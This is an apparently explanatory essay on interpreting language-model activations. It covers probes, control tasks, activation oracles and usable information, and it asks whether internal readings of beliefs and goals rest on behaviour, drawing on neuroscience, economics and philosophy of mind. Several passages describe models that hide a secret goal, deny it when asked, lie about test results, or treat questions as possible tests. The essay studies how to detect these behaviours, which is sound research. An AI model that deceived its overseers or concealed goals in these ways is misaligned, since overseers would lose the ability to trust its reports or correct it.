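The reward can also fail to favour true information. Lek and colleagues give the example of an activation that is equally likely to point left, right, up or down. The description "horizontal" rules out half the possibilities, but the best single guess is still zero, the average of left and right, so it is no closer than before. They therefore trained the second model to represent the whole range of activations that fit a description. With this change, the descriptions stayed nearly as useful, and invented claims increased less during training.

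### The probe's share of the work

A probe may predict a property accurately because the model has computed the property, or because the activations preserve the input and the probe computes the property from it. With enough capacity and training data, a probe can learn almost any task the second way.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can learn by itself. They were studying whether ELMo, an early network for representing words in context, encodes parts of speech. For comparison, they created a *control task* by randomly assigning each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags, which the word keeps wherever it appears. ELMo can't have learned these random tags, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus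 its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the large MLP can memorise nearly everything, so its accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Shrinking its hidden layer makes memorising harder and barely lowers its accuracy on the real task. Training on fewer examples also helped. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the probe during training, did not help, although it is the most popular way of restraining a probe.

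Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject selectivity as a way of choosing probes. They point out that the ideal solution to the control task is pure memorisation, so selectivity favours probes that are bad at remembering, although memory is part of knowing a language. They recommend using the most accurate probe available, whatever its size. This makes sense for measuring how much information the activations contain, but less sense for measuring how much of the work of extracting a property the model has already done.

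A control also has to be able to use the same shortcut that a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) copies activations from a model's written reasoning into another run and uses probes to predict which of these patches will succeed. Patches from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting an activation's position. To rule this out, the researchers trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations from the same position. The real probes beat the controls by an average of 28 percentage points of AUROC for one model and 26 for another.

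Besides memorisation, there is a danger that an oracle will add information from its own training to what it reads from the activations. In Anthropic's example, a model has picked up several clues that a user is Irish but hasn't drawn that conclusion. An oracle might put the clues together and report that the model believes the user is Irish. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) demonstrated a similar problem in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* They trained a tool of this kind on facts about invented people, then gave it activations from a model that had never been trained on those facts. The tool still named the people's favourite foods correctly 45% of the time. It must have recovered the people's names from the activations and supplied the foods from its own training.

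*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) proposes giving an oracle activations from the same stretch of text in different contexts and checking whether its answers differ. If they don't, the oracle is probably reading only the words.

### Information about the world and about the model

We can make "adds information" precise by measuring uncertainty in bits. If the answer to a yes-or-no question has probability *p* of being yes, our uncertainty is

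−*p* log<sub>2</sub> *p* − (1 − *p*) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*).

Our uncertainty is 1 bit when *p* is 50%, about 0.47 bits when it is 90%, and 0 when we are certain. The information that a piece of evidence carries about the question, written I(question; evidence), is the average amount by which it reduces that uncertainty.

Suppose first that we know the model exactly and are uncertain about something in the outside world, *Y*, such as whether the user is a doctor. The model computes its activations *H* from its input *X*, so the *data-processing inequality* applies:

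I(*Y*; *H*) ≤ I(*Y*; *X*).

No calculation on the input can add information about *Y*, because anyone with the input could do the same calculation. This holds even though a model that reads "Lyon" may well represent "France", which isn't in the text. The link between the two was already in the model, and we have assumed that we know the model.

Pimentel and colleagues go further, arguing that two different sentences will practically never produce the same activations in BERT, another network that represents words in context. In principle, we could therefore recover the sentence from the activations, so the activations and the sentence contain exactly the same information about grammar. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that looking for grammar in the activations is pointless under this definition of information.

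The inequality also explains why some tests of activation readers show so little. Li and colleagues tested such tools on questions like which currency a country uses. A version of Llama that read activations got 64% right on average, as did an ordinary Llama that read the text instead.

The situation changes if we are uncertain about a property of the model, *Z*, such as whether it has a hidden goal. Activations depend on the model as well as on the input, so they can tell us things about the model that the input can't. Writing U for uncertainty and *B* for the behaviour we have observed, we can define what activations add as

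I(*Z*; *H* | *B*) = U(*Z* | *B*) − U(*Z* | *B*, *H*).

This is our uncertainty about *Z* given the behaviour, minus the uncertainty that remains once we also have the activations. Its value depends on what we include in *B*.

Suppose we toss a coin to choose between two models, one with a hidden goal and one without, and ask the chosen model whether it has such a goal. Let *B* be the behavioural record, here our question and the text of the reply. Both models always answer no, so *B* carries 0 bits about which model we have, and 1 bit of uncertainty remains. Now we apply a probe to the model's activations that gives the right verdict 90% of the time for each model. Whichever verdict it gives, we become 90% sure, which leaves about 0.47 bits of uncertainty. The verdict therefore carries about 0.53 bits. The activations may carry more, since the verdict reduces thousands of numbers to a yes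 or no.

Next we allow a behavioural experiment that asks one more question. If the two models always answer it differently, the answer provides 1 bit, almost twice as much as the probe. Once *B* includes that answer, no uncertainty remains, so the activations add no information.

Real questions are rarely so decisive. Suppose instead that the model with the goal recommends Bird Labs, the fictional cloud provider, in 30% of its replies about renting chips, and the other model never does. One such question gives only 0.17 bits on average, because most replies from either model contain no recommendation. Four separate questions give 0.56 bits, slightly more than the probe, and ten give 0.91. The probe therefore gives about as much information as four good questions, so it is mainly useful when the auditor doesn't know which questions to ask.

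### Information that an observer can use

An auditor normally needs the model's weights, the billions of numbers fixed in training, to obtain its activations. She can compute the activations exactly from the weights and the input. By the same reasoning as before, the activations add no information beyond what is in the weights and the input, even about *Z*. An ideal observer could work out which of the two models has the hidden goal by studying only their weights. No human auditor can do this, so reading the activations is still useful.

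Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, developed a measure that takes the observer's limits into account. They replace the ideal observer with one who has to choose from a limited set of prediction rules, V, such as all linear probes. Her uncertainty, U<sub>V</sub>, is the lowest average cross-entropy that any rule in the set can achieve. *Usable information* is how far the evidence reduces it:

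I<sub>V</sub>(*H* → *Z*) = U<sub>V</sub>(*Z*) − U<sub>V</sub>(*Z* | *H*).

If V contains every possible rule, this is the same as ordinary information. With a smaller set, computation can create usable information. In an example from Xu and colleagues, an ideal observer learns as much about the enemy's plans from intercepted encrypted messages as from the decrypted ones, but a reader who can't break the code learns nothing until somebody decrypts them. Similarly, a language model can turn facts that are hard to work out from the text into facts that a linear probe can read from its activations.

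A linear probe can fail to read a property even when the activations contain the information. For example, suppose a property holds when exactly one of two numbers is 1, where each number is 0 or 1 and all four combinations are equally common. The two numbers determine the property completely, so they carry 1 bit about it. An MLP can use all of that bit, but a linear probe can use none of it, because it can do no better than predict 50% every time. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the general point that a representation can have high total information but low usable information.

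This resolves much of the disagreement about probe size. Pimentel and colleagues wanted to estimate total information, and the best-performing probe is always the right one for that. But even their estimates depended on what their probes could learn. They compared BERT's activations with fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every context. In theory, BERT's activations must contain at least as much information about parts of speech as fastText's vectors. Yet in six of eleven languages, their estimates were no higher for BERT, which they attribute to the difficulty of learning from limited data. They call for a measure of how easily a probe can extract information, and note that Xu and colleagues may have provided one.

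Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) used this measure in *Conditional probing* to estimate what activations add to a baseline. Researchers had usually trained one probe on the activations and another on the baseline, then compared their scores. This comparison can hide what the activations add. Suppose the activations encode parts of speech only for ambiguous words such as "love". Most words aren't ambiguous, so a probe on the activations would score worse than a probe that sees only the word, and the activations would seem to add nothing. Hewitt and colleagues instead trained one probe on the baseline alone and another on the baseline and the activations together. The second probe's improvement over the first estimates the usable version of I(*Z*; *H* | *B*).

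When they applied this to RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, they found that the only part-of-speech information fading in the later layers was what anyone could get from the word itself. The information RoBERTa derived from the context lasted much longer. Before this, part-of-speech information in general had seemed to fade in those layers.

The same method suits lie detection, with a transcript as the baseline. A probe that scores worse than a text-only judge can still be useful if it catches lies the judge misses, while one that scores as well as the judge may catch the same lies. A better judge gets more out of the transcript, so activations from the same model may add less.

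### Structure that the model doesn't use

Even if a property is easy to read from a model's activations, the model may not use it. Suppose a network takes in two numbers, *x* and *y*, and processes each separately. If every pair in the data lies on a spiral, the activations will also lie on some version of a spiral. A probe could learn to report how far along the spiral each point is, even though the network would do the same calculation if there were no spiral. Real data is full of such patterns, and a model of limited size can't use them all.

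Some researchers take this as a reason to doubt that we can understand models by analysing one layer's activations at a time. Suppose a model represents red and blue squares and circles, and its later layers use colour and shape separately. A sparse autoencoder will tend to find four features, such as "red square", because then each shape activates one feature instead of two. Or suppose ten hidden units approximate the square of a number, and the next layer uses only the combination that gives the square. The other nine independent directions are by-products, but the activations alone don't show this. To find out what the model uses, we have to look at what later layers do.

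One reply is that a description can be useful even if it doesn't divide things up as the model does. If we can detect red squares and red circles, we can detect red things. We can also test whether the model uses a feature by changing it during a run and seeing whether the output changes. This is good evidence, but changing the direction that best predicts a property may not change that property, or may change other things too. Researchers can also include the later layers in the analysis, for example with transcoders, which learn to predict a layer's output from its input. But researchers who do this partly concede the objection, which was only that one layer's activations are not enough by themselves.

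How much it matters whether the model uses the information depends on what the reading is for. The claim that a model *believes* its answer is false seems to require that the information plays some part in what the model does. A lie detector only has to be accurate, so it can rely on a pattern that the model ignores. But such a pattern may not hold in other settings. If most of the lies in the training data were about medicine, a probe might learn to detect medical conversations instead of lies. It would do well on similar data but wrongly flag honest conversations about medicine.

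## The argument that every internal reading rests on behaviour

Before a probe can learn to detect lies, somebody has to decide which replies to label as lies. If people decide this by looking at what models say and do, a probe may seem to be only a roundabout way of using behaviour. The argument has four steps:

1. An activation is a list of numbers. It tells us nothing about an agent's beliefs or goals until someone maps it to a property, such as "the model believes this statement is false".
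2. Researchers fit this mapping to labels, and they need more labels to check it.
3. The labels come from behaviour.
4. Therefore an internal reading can extend what we know from behaviour, but can never replace it.

"Behaviour" here means observed outputs, whether from an existing record or a behavioural experiment. It can't mean complete input-output behaviour, because nobody has a complete record to make labels from.

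Few people would dispute that activations need interpreting, since even the features a sparse autoencoder extracts from them need labels. The claim that all such labels come from behaviour is less obvious.

### Where the labels come from

Hollinsworth and colleagues built their probes to detect "knowing falsehoods", statements a model makes while believing them false. To label examples, they needed a rule for deciding when a model believes something. They accept as evidence what the model says when it has no reason to lie, the information in its context, and what it learned in training.

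To find out what a model says when it has no reason to lie, researchers start with a prompt that pressures it to deny something. They then remove the pressure, change as little else as possible, and see whether the model now asserts what it denied before. This is a behavioural experiment, so the resulting labels come from behaviour.

Labels can also come from evidence in the context. If a tool reports that a program has failed its tests and the model tells the user that it passed, anyone reading the transcript can label the statement false. Hollinsworth and colleagues labelled their whole training set of 163,016 transcripts from the context or from well-known facts. For about three-quarters of it, they took conversations from existing datasets and added a follow-up question such as "Did you answer accurately?" The answer "Yes" counts as honest if the earlier answer was accurate and as a lie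 if it wasn't. Most of the models they probed had written none of these transcripts and only read them while the researchers saved the activations.

These labels don't come from anything the probed model did, but they assume that it takes in the information in its context. If a model overlooked the failed tests, its claim that the program passed was a mistake and not a lie. Hollinsworth and colleagues say that they don't need to check a "competent" model's beliefs example by example. That seems reasonable, but we call a model competent because it usually makes proper use of such information in its replies. They also estimate that only 0.74% of their labels are wrong, based on a comparison with the verdicts of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. That comparison tests whether the transcripts fit the definition of a falsehood, not whether the probed model believed what the context said.

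As for training, a model counts as believing a fact if it achieves a low loss on a body of text and could do so only by having absorbed that fact. The loss is the cross-entropy penalty we used to fit a probe, applied here to the model's next-token predictions. Researchers calculate it from output probabilities, so it measures behaviour. It also leaves open whether the model believes the fact or has just learned to recite it. Cooney and colleagues, who raised this worry about existing model organisms, trained 13 new ones and looked for signs that the models held the intended beliefs. They found behavioural evidence in the models' written reasoning and in how the models acted in situations unlike their training.

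Still, a model's training history is evidence about it that doesn't come from its own behaviour. If one of two models was trained on thousands of documents describing a secret goal and the other wasn't, we have reason to expect them to differ before either produces any output. But we trust this kind of training to work because it has changed the behaviour of other models.

The claim that labels come from behaviour is true only in a loose sense. Every label depends on some behaviour, but it may be the behaviour of other models, or of the same model in easier cases. So a probe could still be informative about a case where we can learn nothing from the model's own behaviour.

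### Several properties can fit the same labels

Correct labels don't determine what a probe detects. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, showed this for probes meant to detect whether a model takes a statement to be true. They repeated an experiment by Azaria and Mitchell, who had trained probes on simple statements about topics such as animals, cities and companies. For example, "Tripoli is a city in Libya" is labelled true and "The hyena has a freshwater habitat" false. Each probe was a small neural network, and its only input was the activations of LLaMA 30b, a language model from Meta, near the end of the statement. Levinstein and Herrmann tested each probe on a topic missing from its training data.

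The probes did fairly well until Levinstein and Herrmann negated the statements, for example by changing "The earth orbits the sun" to "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The table shows the range of accuracy across three layers. About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would get 50%.

| Topic | Original statements | Negated statements | Negated statements, after more training |
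|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83% | 37–41% | 53–60% |
| Companies | 72–77% | 43–56% | 57–63% |

The last column gives results for new probes trained on the original versions of the test statements and on negated statements about the other topic. These probes still did only slightly better than guessing. A probe that detected truth but ignored the word "not" would have scored about 18% on the negated facts, so these probes weren't doing that either. They detected some property that correlates with truth in plain affirmative sentences but not reliably elsewhere.

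Levinstein and Herrmann list properties that would have fitted the original labels about as well as truth does, including "true and contains no negation", "true and commonly believed", "true or asserted in textbooks" and "accepted by the scientific community". Adding examples can rule out some of these. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, dealt with negation by finding two directions in the activations. One separates true from false statements in general, and the other reverses when a statement is negative. Their classifier was 94% accurate on simple statements. But finding the two directions takes labelled examples of both affirmative and negative statements, so somebody first had to notice the problem and supply labels that could solve it.

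"True" is much harder to separate from "widely believed". To separate them, we need statements on which we are sure that common opinion is wrong. The original data labels as true the statement that humans have five senses. Scientists would dispute that, so a probe for common opinion would do better on this example than a probe for truth. Common opinion could easily be wrong about other statements, such as the claim that a $15 minimum wage would increase unemployment, but we can't label those with any confidence, and they are the ones on which we would most like to use a truth probe.

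### Doing without labels

If labels are the problem, we could try to find truth in the activations without them. Burns and colleagues proposed a way to do this in 2022, called contrast-consistent search. It relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. The probe outputs a probability *p* for the statement and *q* for its negation, and training reduces the penalty

(1 − *p* − *q*)<sup>2</sup> + min(*p*, *q*)<sup>2</sup>.

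The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second stops the probe from outputting 0.5 every time. Outputs of 0.6 and 0.4 give a penalty of 0.16, while 0.99 and 0.01 give 0.0001. The penalty does not depend on which statement is true.

Burns and colleagues reported accuracies often above 80%, but only 62% for the one model they tested with the same basic design as today's chatbots. When Levinstein and Herrmann tried the method on LLaMA with simple statements and their negations, the probes achieved a very low penalty but were only 50–57% accurate. Most of the probes had learned to recognise the word "not", even though the researchers had first normalised the activations in a way that should have hidden the difference between plain and negated statements. At the last layer, the average output was 0.97 for plain statements and 0.04 for negated ones.

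A better way of hiding it might help, but consistency would still be too weak a test. The probability that a statement is true and widely believed and the probability that it is false or not widely believed also add up to 1, and the same holds for any other property in place of "widely believed". A probe can therefore be perfectly consistent without detecting truth, so we have to compare its outputs with labels to find out whether it does.

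### From truth to belief

A probe that detects truth still might not tell us what the model believes, because training rewards the probe for being right, regardless of what the model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann compare this to a man who forecasts stock prices using tips from an uncle who is always wrong. The man reverses each tip and does very well. His forecasts depend entirely on his uncle's tips, but they are the opposite of what his uncle believes.

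The uncle's behaviour would show that they aren't his beliefs, because he doesn't act on them and buys shares according to his own forecasts. Levinstein and Herrmann borrow three conditions from the philosopher Harding for when a pattern of activations represents something: the pattern must carry information about that thing, the system must use the pattern, and the pattern must be able to be wrong. A probe's accuracy is evidence only that the pattern carries information, so we need other evidence, such as an intervention on the activations, to show that the system uses it.

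Friedman and Duede point out that even this may not be enough, because a model could use a statement that it accepts without believing. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same from one situation to the next, while what we accept depends on what is at stake. For example, a builder who isn't sure what materials will cost may accept the highest estimate in her budget, although she believes the real figure will be lower and would use a different number if she were betting on the price.

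The usual datasets of true and false statements never vary the stakes, so a probe that detects acceptance could fit their labels just as well as one that detects belief. Friedman and Duede leave open the possibility of a better dataset, but they say designing one would be a research task in itself. It would have to include cases where a model accepts something without believing it, and we would probably need behavioural experiments to find those cases.

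But activations can sometimes help us choose between candidate properties. In one series of experiments, a network was trained on the moves of the board game Othello but was never shown a board. Researchers first labelled each square by the colour of its disc, black or white, and linear probes did badly. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) instead labelled the discs by whether they belonged to the player about to move, and linear probes did well. Friedman and Duede cite this as a warning that researchers may project their own concepts onto a network. The warning is fair, but researchers also found the mistake by probing the activations. Neither set of labels came from the network's behaviour, since anyone who knows the rules can work out the board from the moves.

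### The parallel in neuroscience

Friedman and Duede model their argument on a paper by Krakauer and colleagues (2017), who complained that neuroscientists had become too absorbed in recording and manipulating brain circuits. Krakauer and colleagues doubted that anyone could discover flight by studying an ostrich feather. We have to know that birds fly by flapping their wings before we can ask what feathers contribute.

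Research on weakly electric fish provides a more detailed example. These fish find their way in the dark by sensing distortions in an electric field that they produce. When two of them meet, each changes its signal so that they don't jam each other. Researchers had studied this response by applying electrical signals to the whole fish. They realised only when they observed the fish hunting that signals covering the whole body mostly come from other fish, whereas prey affects a small area. They then tried signals confined to a small area and discovered a filtering mechanism that they would otherwise have missed.

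This is good evidence that behaviour shows researchers where to look. It doesn't show that behaviour would have been enough, because nobody could have found the filter by watching fish hunt. It also doesn't show that we need new behavioural evidence to interpret every recording of a mechanism we already understand. Friedman and Duede say that work on internals deserves to continue, though they don't expect it to provide even the largest part of the explanation.

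### Calibrating on one group and testing another

The main reply to the argument is that we can calibrate an instrument in cases where behaviour is informative and then use it in cases where behaviour isn't. Doctors do something like this for patients with severe brain injuries who can't speak or respond to commands.

In *Detecting Awareness in the Vegetative State* (2006), Owen and colleagues studied a woman whose doctors had found no sign of awareness. The researchers asked her to imagine playing tennis and then walking through her home, while they recorded her brain activity with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen. In healthy people, the two tasks activate different parts of the brain. The woman's brain showed the same patterns, and the researchers concluded that she was aware of herself and her surroundings.

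We know what a scan of someone imagining tennis looks like because healthy volunteers can follow instructions to imagine it and confirm that they did. The scans' calibration therefore depended on behaviour, but not on the woman's own, since she did nothing that anyone could see.

In *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness*, Bodien, Allanson and colleagues (2024) applied tests of this kind to 353 adults at six centres. Staff examined each patient at the bedside using a standard scale, without knowing the scan results. Within a week of that examination, the patient also received commands such as "imagine opening and closing your hand" during fMRI, electroencephalography (EEG, which records electrical activity through the scalp) or both. Of the 241 patients who didn't respond to commands at the bedside, 60 (25%) responded on at least one of the brain tests. Even among the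 140 whose bedside diagnosis was coma or a vegetative state, 28 responded.

The same study shows that the brain tests often miss people who can follow commands. Of another 112 patients who followed commands at the bedside, only 43 (38%) responded on a brain test, so a negative result is weak evidence that a patient can't follow commands. Healthy volunteers had done better, with 70–100% responding, but in small groups of 5 to 16. Bodien and colleagues suggest that the brain tests are harder than the bedside ones because a patient has to keep up the task for minutes. They also set strict thresholds to avoid false positives, which makes real responses easier to miss.

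The positive results matter more for the argument, and they are harder to check. False alarms could account for all 60 only if the tests gave one for a quarter of unresponsive patients, which seems unlikely given the strict thresholds. However, fMRI and EEG barely agreed with each other, scoring 0.02–0.04 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The share of unresponsive patients with a positive result also ranged from 2% at one centre to 45% at another, though differences in methods and patients may explain much of this. Bodien and colleagues also mention that patients' awareness fluctuates, and that the two instruments may not measure quite the same thing.

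### What justifies the extrapolation

Calibrating on volunteers helps only if the same activity means the same thing in a patient. When Owen and colleagues published their result, the neuroscientist Lionel Naccache questioned it, as the British Psychological Society reported. He argued that the patient had relatively little brain damage, so we shouldn't generalise from her to the many vegetative patients with massive damage. He also asked why she didn't move if she was conscious and her motor pathways were intact. Naccache later co-authored the 2024 study with Owen.

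One reason to trust the extrapolation is that volunteers and patients share a mechanism. Human brains are built alike, and the regions involved in imagining movement don't normally take on an unrelated function after an accident. This argument relies on biology and couldn't be made from behaviour alone, but it weakens as the brain damage gets worse.

The design of the test also gives a reason to doubt that hearing the word "tennis" automatically sets off the activity. The response must last for minutes, and a brief automatic reaction wouldn't be expected to last that long. *Uncovering Consciousness in Unresponsive ICU Patients* likewise distinguishes patients who follow commands from those whose brains process speech without any evidence of conscious processing.

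A later experiment by Owen's team weakened the objection further. Discover magazine's *#41: Scans Unlock Hidden Life in Vegetative Brains* reports that the team questioned a man who had given no intelligible response for five years, asking him, for example, whether he had a brother. He was to imagine walking around his house for "yes" and playing tennis for "no". He answered, and an automatic reaction to the words was unlikely to have produced the right code for each question. The scanner had in effect given him a new way to behave, and the experimenters could check his answers against the facts just as they could have checked spoken ones.

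Later outcomes can also support an extrapolation. According to Bodien and colleagues, earlier studies linked positive brain tests to faster recovery and better outcomes a year after the injury. So the tests carried information that the bedside examination had missed, although this doesn't prove that the patients were aware at the time.

Language models make some of this easier, because a probe can be trained and used on the same network, with no injury in between. But a probe trained on statements that contradict a tool's output may not work when a model denies a secret goal, because the network may process the two cases differently. Researchers can test this on a model organism that they gave a secret goal, as Hollinsworth and colleagues did. If the probe works, we have more reason to trust it on the next type of lie. Every such test needs a case that somebody can label, though, and nobody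 yet knows how to label the lies we most want to catch. A model that developed a secret goal by itself might conceal it differently from one that got it from researchers.

Behavioural experiments also require extrapolation. A model that is honest in a thousand tests may not be honest in the next situation, and Friedman and Duede accept that we can't simply assume behaviour in one context will carry over to another. So the need to extrapolate is no reason to prefer behaviour to activations. The choice should depend on which extrapolation has better support in the case at hand, and sometimes the two will support each other.

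### The same dispute in economics

Economists have argued about a similar question for years. Many infer what people want from what they choose, and treat a "utility function" as a compact description of those choices. Gul and Pesendorfer defended a strict version of this approach in *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008). Dietrich and List (2012) summarise it in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* as the view that economic theories should be tested only against evidence about choices, and that two theories that imply the same choices are the same theory.

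One argument for leaving the brain out of economics is that economic theories don't describe it. A theory of choice contains no claims about the amygdala, a part of the brain involved in fear, so no discovery about the amygdala could refute it. A commentary on Econlib (2006) accepted this but argued that Gul and Pesendorfer went too far. For example, economic theory leaves open whether people value money for itself, and we could learn something about that by checking whether their brains react to money as they do to things they can consume immediately.

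Gul and Pesendorfer had written that their opponents could offer no example of anyone measuring a parameter of choice through brain imaging. Camerer, in *The case for mindful economics*, replied with a case in which brain scans had predicted choices. He and his colleagues had estimated each person's ambiguity aversion, the tendency to avoid bets whose odds are unknown, from choices between bets. They found that people with less aversion also had less activity in the right orbitofrontal cortex. They extended this relationship to people with no activity there, which gave a predicted value of 0.85. Later, they estimated the same parameter from the choices of patients with damage to that region and got 0.82.

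This is quite close to how researchers use a probe. They calibrated the scans with choices, applied the result to people outside the calibration group, and checked it with more choices. The prediction for the patients is only one number, and Camerer doesn't say how far off it could have been by chance. But the researchers made it before anyone had used the patients' choices to estimate the parameter.

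Camerer also describes a game in which one player knows a fact and sends another player a possibly misleading message about it. The sender's pupils widen more the bigger the deception. Players in such games tend to be more honest than theory predicts, perhaps because they feel guilty about lying or because a good lie is difficult to work out. If a sender's pupils widen while she is looking at what the other player stands to gain or lose, that suggests guilt, and if they widen without her looking at this, that suggests difficulty. Camerer concedes that a long series of experiments on choices could settle the question without measuring anyone's pupils, but he argues that the measurement costs almost nothing and could settle it sooner. This is a weaker claim than saying that choices could never settle it, but it is enough for many uses of activations.

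Sometimes the choices aren't available, as when a company wants to know how many people will buy a product that doesn't exist yet. Smith, Bernheim and colleagues (2014), in *Neural Activity Reveals Preferences Without Choices*, recorded people's brain activity while they considered various items without choosing between them. They used some people's choices to learn how this activity relates to choice, then predicted choices for new items and new groups of people. The predictions were accurate enough to show that the approach is feasible. Here too, the model had to be trained on choices before it could predict others from brain activity alone.

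### Meaning, calibration and evidence

Dietrich and List mainly object that Gul and Pesendorfer confuse the evidence for a theory with what the theory is about. Archaeologists rely on old pots and pans, but their theories are about how people lived. Likewise, even if all our evidence about a model's beliefs came from its outputs, a claim about those beliefs could still be about something other than the outputs. Some philosophers hold that having a belief is just a matter of behaving in certain ways, but they need a separate argument for this, because the way researchers label their data can't show that "the model believes this" means only that it would behave in a certain way.

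Dietrich and List also reject the idea that a science has a fixed stock of admissible evidence. Microscopes let people observe things they had only speculated about. Schipper argues that accepting only evidence from choices leaves standard economics with claims that no general procedure based on choices can test. Bellot and colleagues' medical system raises a similar problem, since two systems could disagree about how many patients a treatment harms and still make all the same decisions.

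The argument is much stronger as a claim about calibration. We can't tell what a probe detects without examples, and when the property is a belief or a goal, our confidence in those examples depends on behaviour at some point. Knowing a model's training history or the contents of its prompt reduces this dependence but doesn't remove it. The failures on negated statements show what can go wrong when the examples are too narrow. Friedman and Duede are right that varied behavioural experiments are among the best ways to find better examples.

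Even if every internal reading is calibrated on behaviour, that behaviour comes from other cases, so a calibrated reading can still add information about a new one. This helps when we can learn little from behaviour in the new case, as with a patient who can't move or a model that gives the same answer whether or not it is lying. A reading can also give us reason to reject a judgement based on behaviour. The bedside examination found no response to commands in 60 patients who then responded in a scanner or an EEG test, and most doctors would now hesitate to say that the bedside examination was right.

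A reading can also tell us things that the kind of experiment behind its labels could not, contrary to the stronger version of the argument. Asking people to follow a command works with healthy volunteers but fails with someone who is paralysed. Removing the pressure to lie may reveal what one model believes but fail with another that treats every question as a possible test. The experiment only has to work often enough to provide good labels. The probe is then useful where the experiment fails, provided that the activations still mean the same thing there.

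## Whether beliefs and goals are more than patterns of behaviour

A probe can reveal what a model believes only if there is a fact about what it believes, and philosophers disagree about what such a fact consists of. If believing something is just a matter of what an agent would do, its complete input-output behaviour determines all its beliefs, and activations are at best a quicker way to discover them. If a belief is a state inside the agent, two agents could behave identically on every possible input and still believe different things. "Behaviour" here means complete input-output behaviour, except in descriptions of actual experiments.

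### Behaviourism and two imaginary cases

Logical behaviourists held that statements about minds are statements about how people behave or would behave. A glass is brittle if it would shatter when struck, even if nobody ever strikes it. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Gilbert Ryle treated the belief that the ice is thin in much the same way, as a readiness to warn others about it, to agree when they mention it and to skate warily. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) points out that, on this view, artificial systems can have beliefs and desires too.

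One difficulty with treating beliefs and desires as patterns of behaviour is that we can't say which behaviour goes with a belief without mentioning what the person wants, or which goes with a desire without mentioning what she believes. For example, somebody who thinks the ice is thin will skate boldly if she wants to fall in.

Hilary Putnam raised a different objection in *Brains and Behavior* (1963). He imagined "super-spartans" who feel pain as we do but have trained themselves never to wince or cry out, and then others who won't even admit to being in pain or to knowing what the word means. If this story makes sense, being in pain can't be the same as being disposed to show it. Putnam compared pain to polio, which doctors first knew by its symptoms. The word "polio" refers to the disease that causes those symptoms, and someone can have the disease without them. He also imagined scientists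 who learn to decode people's unspoken thoughts from waves their brains give off, and who find that the method also works on the people who hide their pain.

A behaviourist can reply that these people would show pain if they stopped caring about their ideal, but this explains the missing behaviour by what they value, which brings back the first difficulty. A better reply is that pain is a special case because it feels like something. Someone could accept Putnam's story about pain and still doubt that anyone could have a belief or a goal that wouldn't show in their behaviour under any circumstances.

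In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block imagined programmers who write down every sensible conversation that could fit into an hour and store them all in a machine. Each time a judge types a line, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything said so far and prints the next line. The machine would converse as well as a person, but Block argued that it has no intelligence of its own, because the programmers did all the thinking in advance.

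The usual reply to Block's machine is that nobody could build it, for the same reason that nobody could collect an agent's complete input-output behaviour. Block answered that the machine only needed to be conceivable, since he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is. Some philosophers accept that the machine thinks, while others say that its conversation shows the intelligence of its programmers.

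The practical reply fails as a defence of behaviourism, but we can learn something about real systems from it. An agent of ordinary size that responds sensibly to a huge variety of new inputs can't be using a lookup table, so its behaviour is evidence about its insides. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) describes a small-scale example, a network that learned a form of clock arithmetic. At first it memorised its training examples and answered all of them correctly, but it did badly on new ones. Much later in training, it developed a general method and began to get the new ones right. Its answers to the training examples were the same in both phases. New questions were enough to reveal the difference, but researchers had to examine the network's internal computation to find out what the method was.

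### Making sense of an agent

Interpretationists deal with the skater by attributing beliefs and desires together. In Robert Stalnaker's version, which Goldstein and Levinstein quote, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if your beliefs were true, and to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy your desires if that belief and your others were true. Goldstein and Lederman similarly say in *What does ChatGPT want?* (2025) that a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by supposing that it has them and is rational.

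*AI Wellbeing* describes an AI agent that has a series of conversations during the day while a party gradually takes shape. Unless we suppose that the agent wants to hold a party, little connects the conversations or explains their result. We might be able to predict every word from the underlying computation without seeing that connection. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) make a similar point in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, where they say that a person's desire for coffee explains why they buy one better than cell biology does.

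Interpretationists disagree about what evidence an interpreter may use. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, contrasts two accounts of interpretation from the 1970s. Donald Davidson's interpreter has only behaviour to go on, while David Lewis's knows everything about a man called Karl as a physical system, including his brain. From those facts she has to work out what Karl believes, wants and means. Chalmers suggests applying Lewis's approach to AI, starting from a network's weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, and relevant facts about its environment.

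In *Real Patterns* (1991), Daniel Dennett asked whether beliefs are real if they are only patterns that an interpreter finds. His example was a picture of black and white bars in which some of the dots have been changed at random. Describing the bars and listing the exceptions is much shorter than describing every dot. Dennett counted a pattern as real, whether or not anybody has noticed it, if it allows a description of the data that is shorter than the full list. Two people might find different patterns in the same picture, one with more exceptions than the other, and both might predict well. Dennett accepted that there may then be no further fact about which of them is right.

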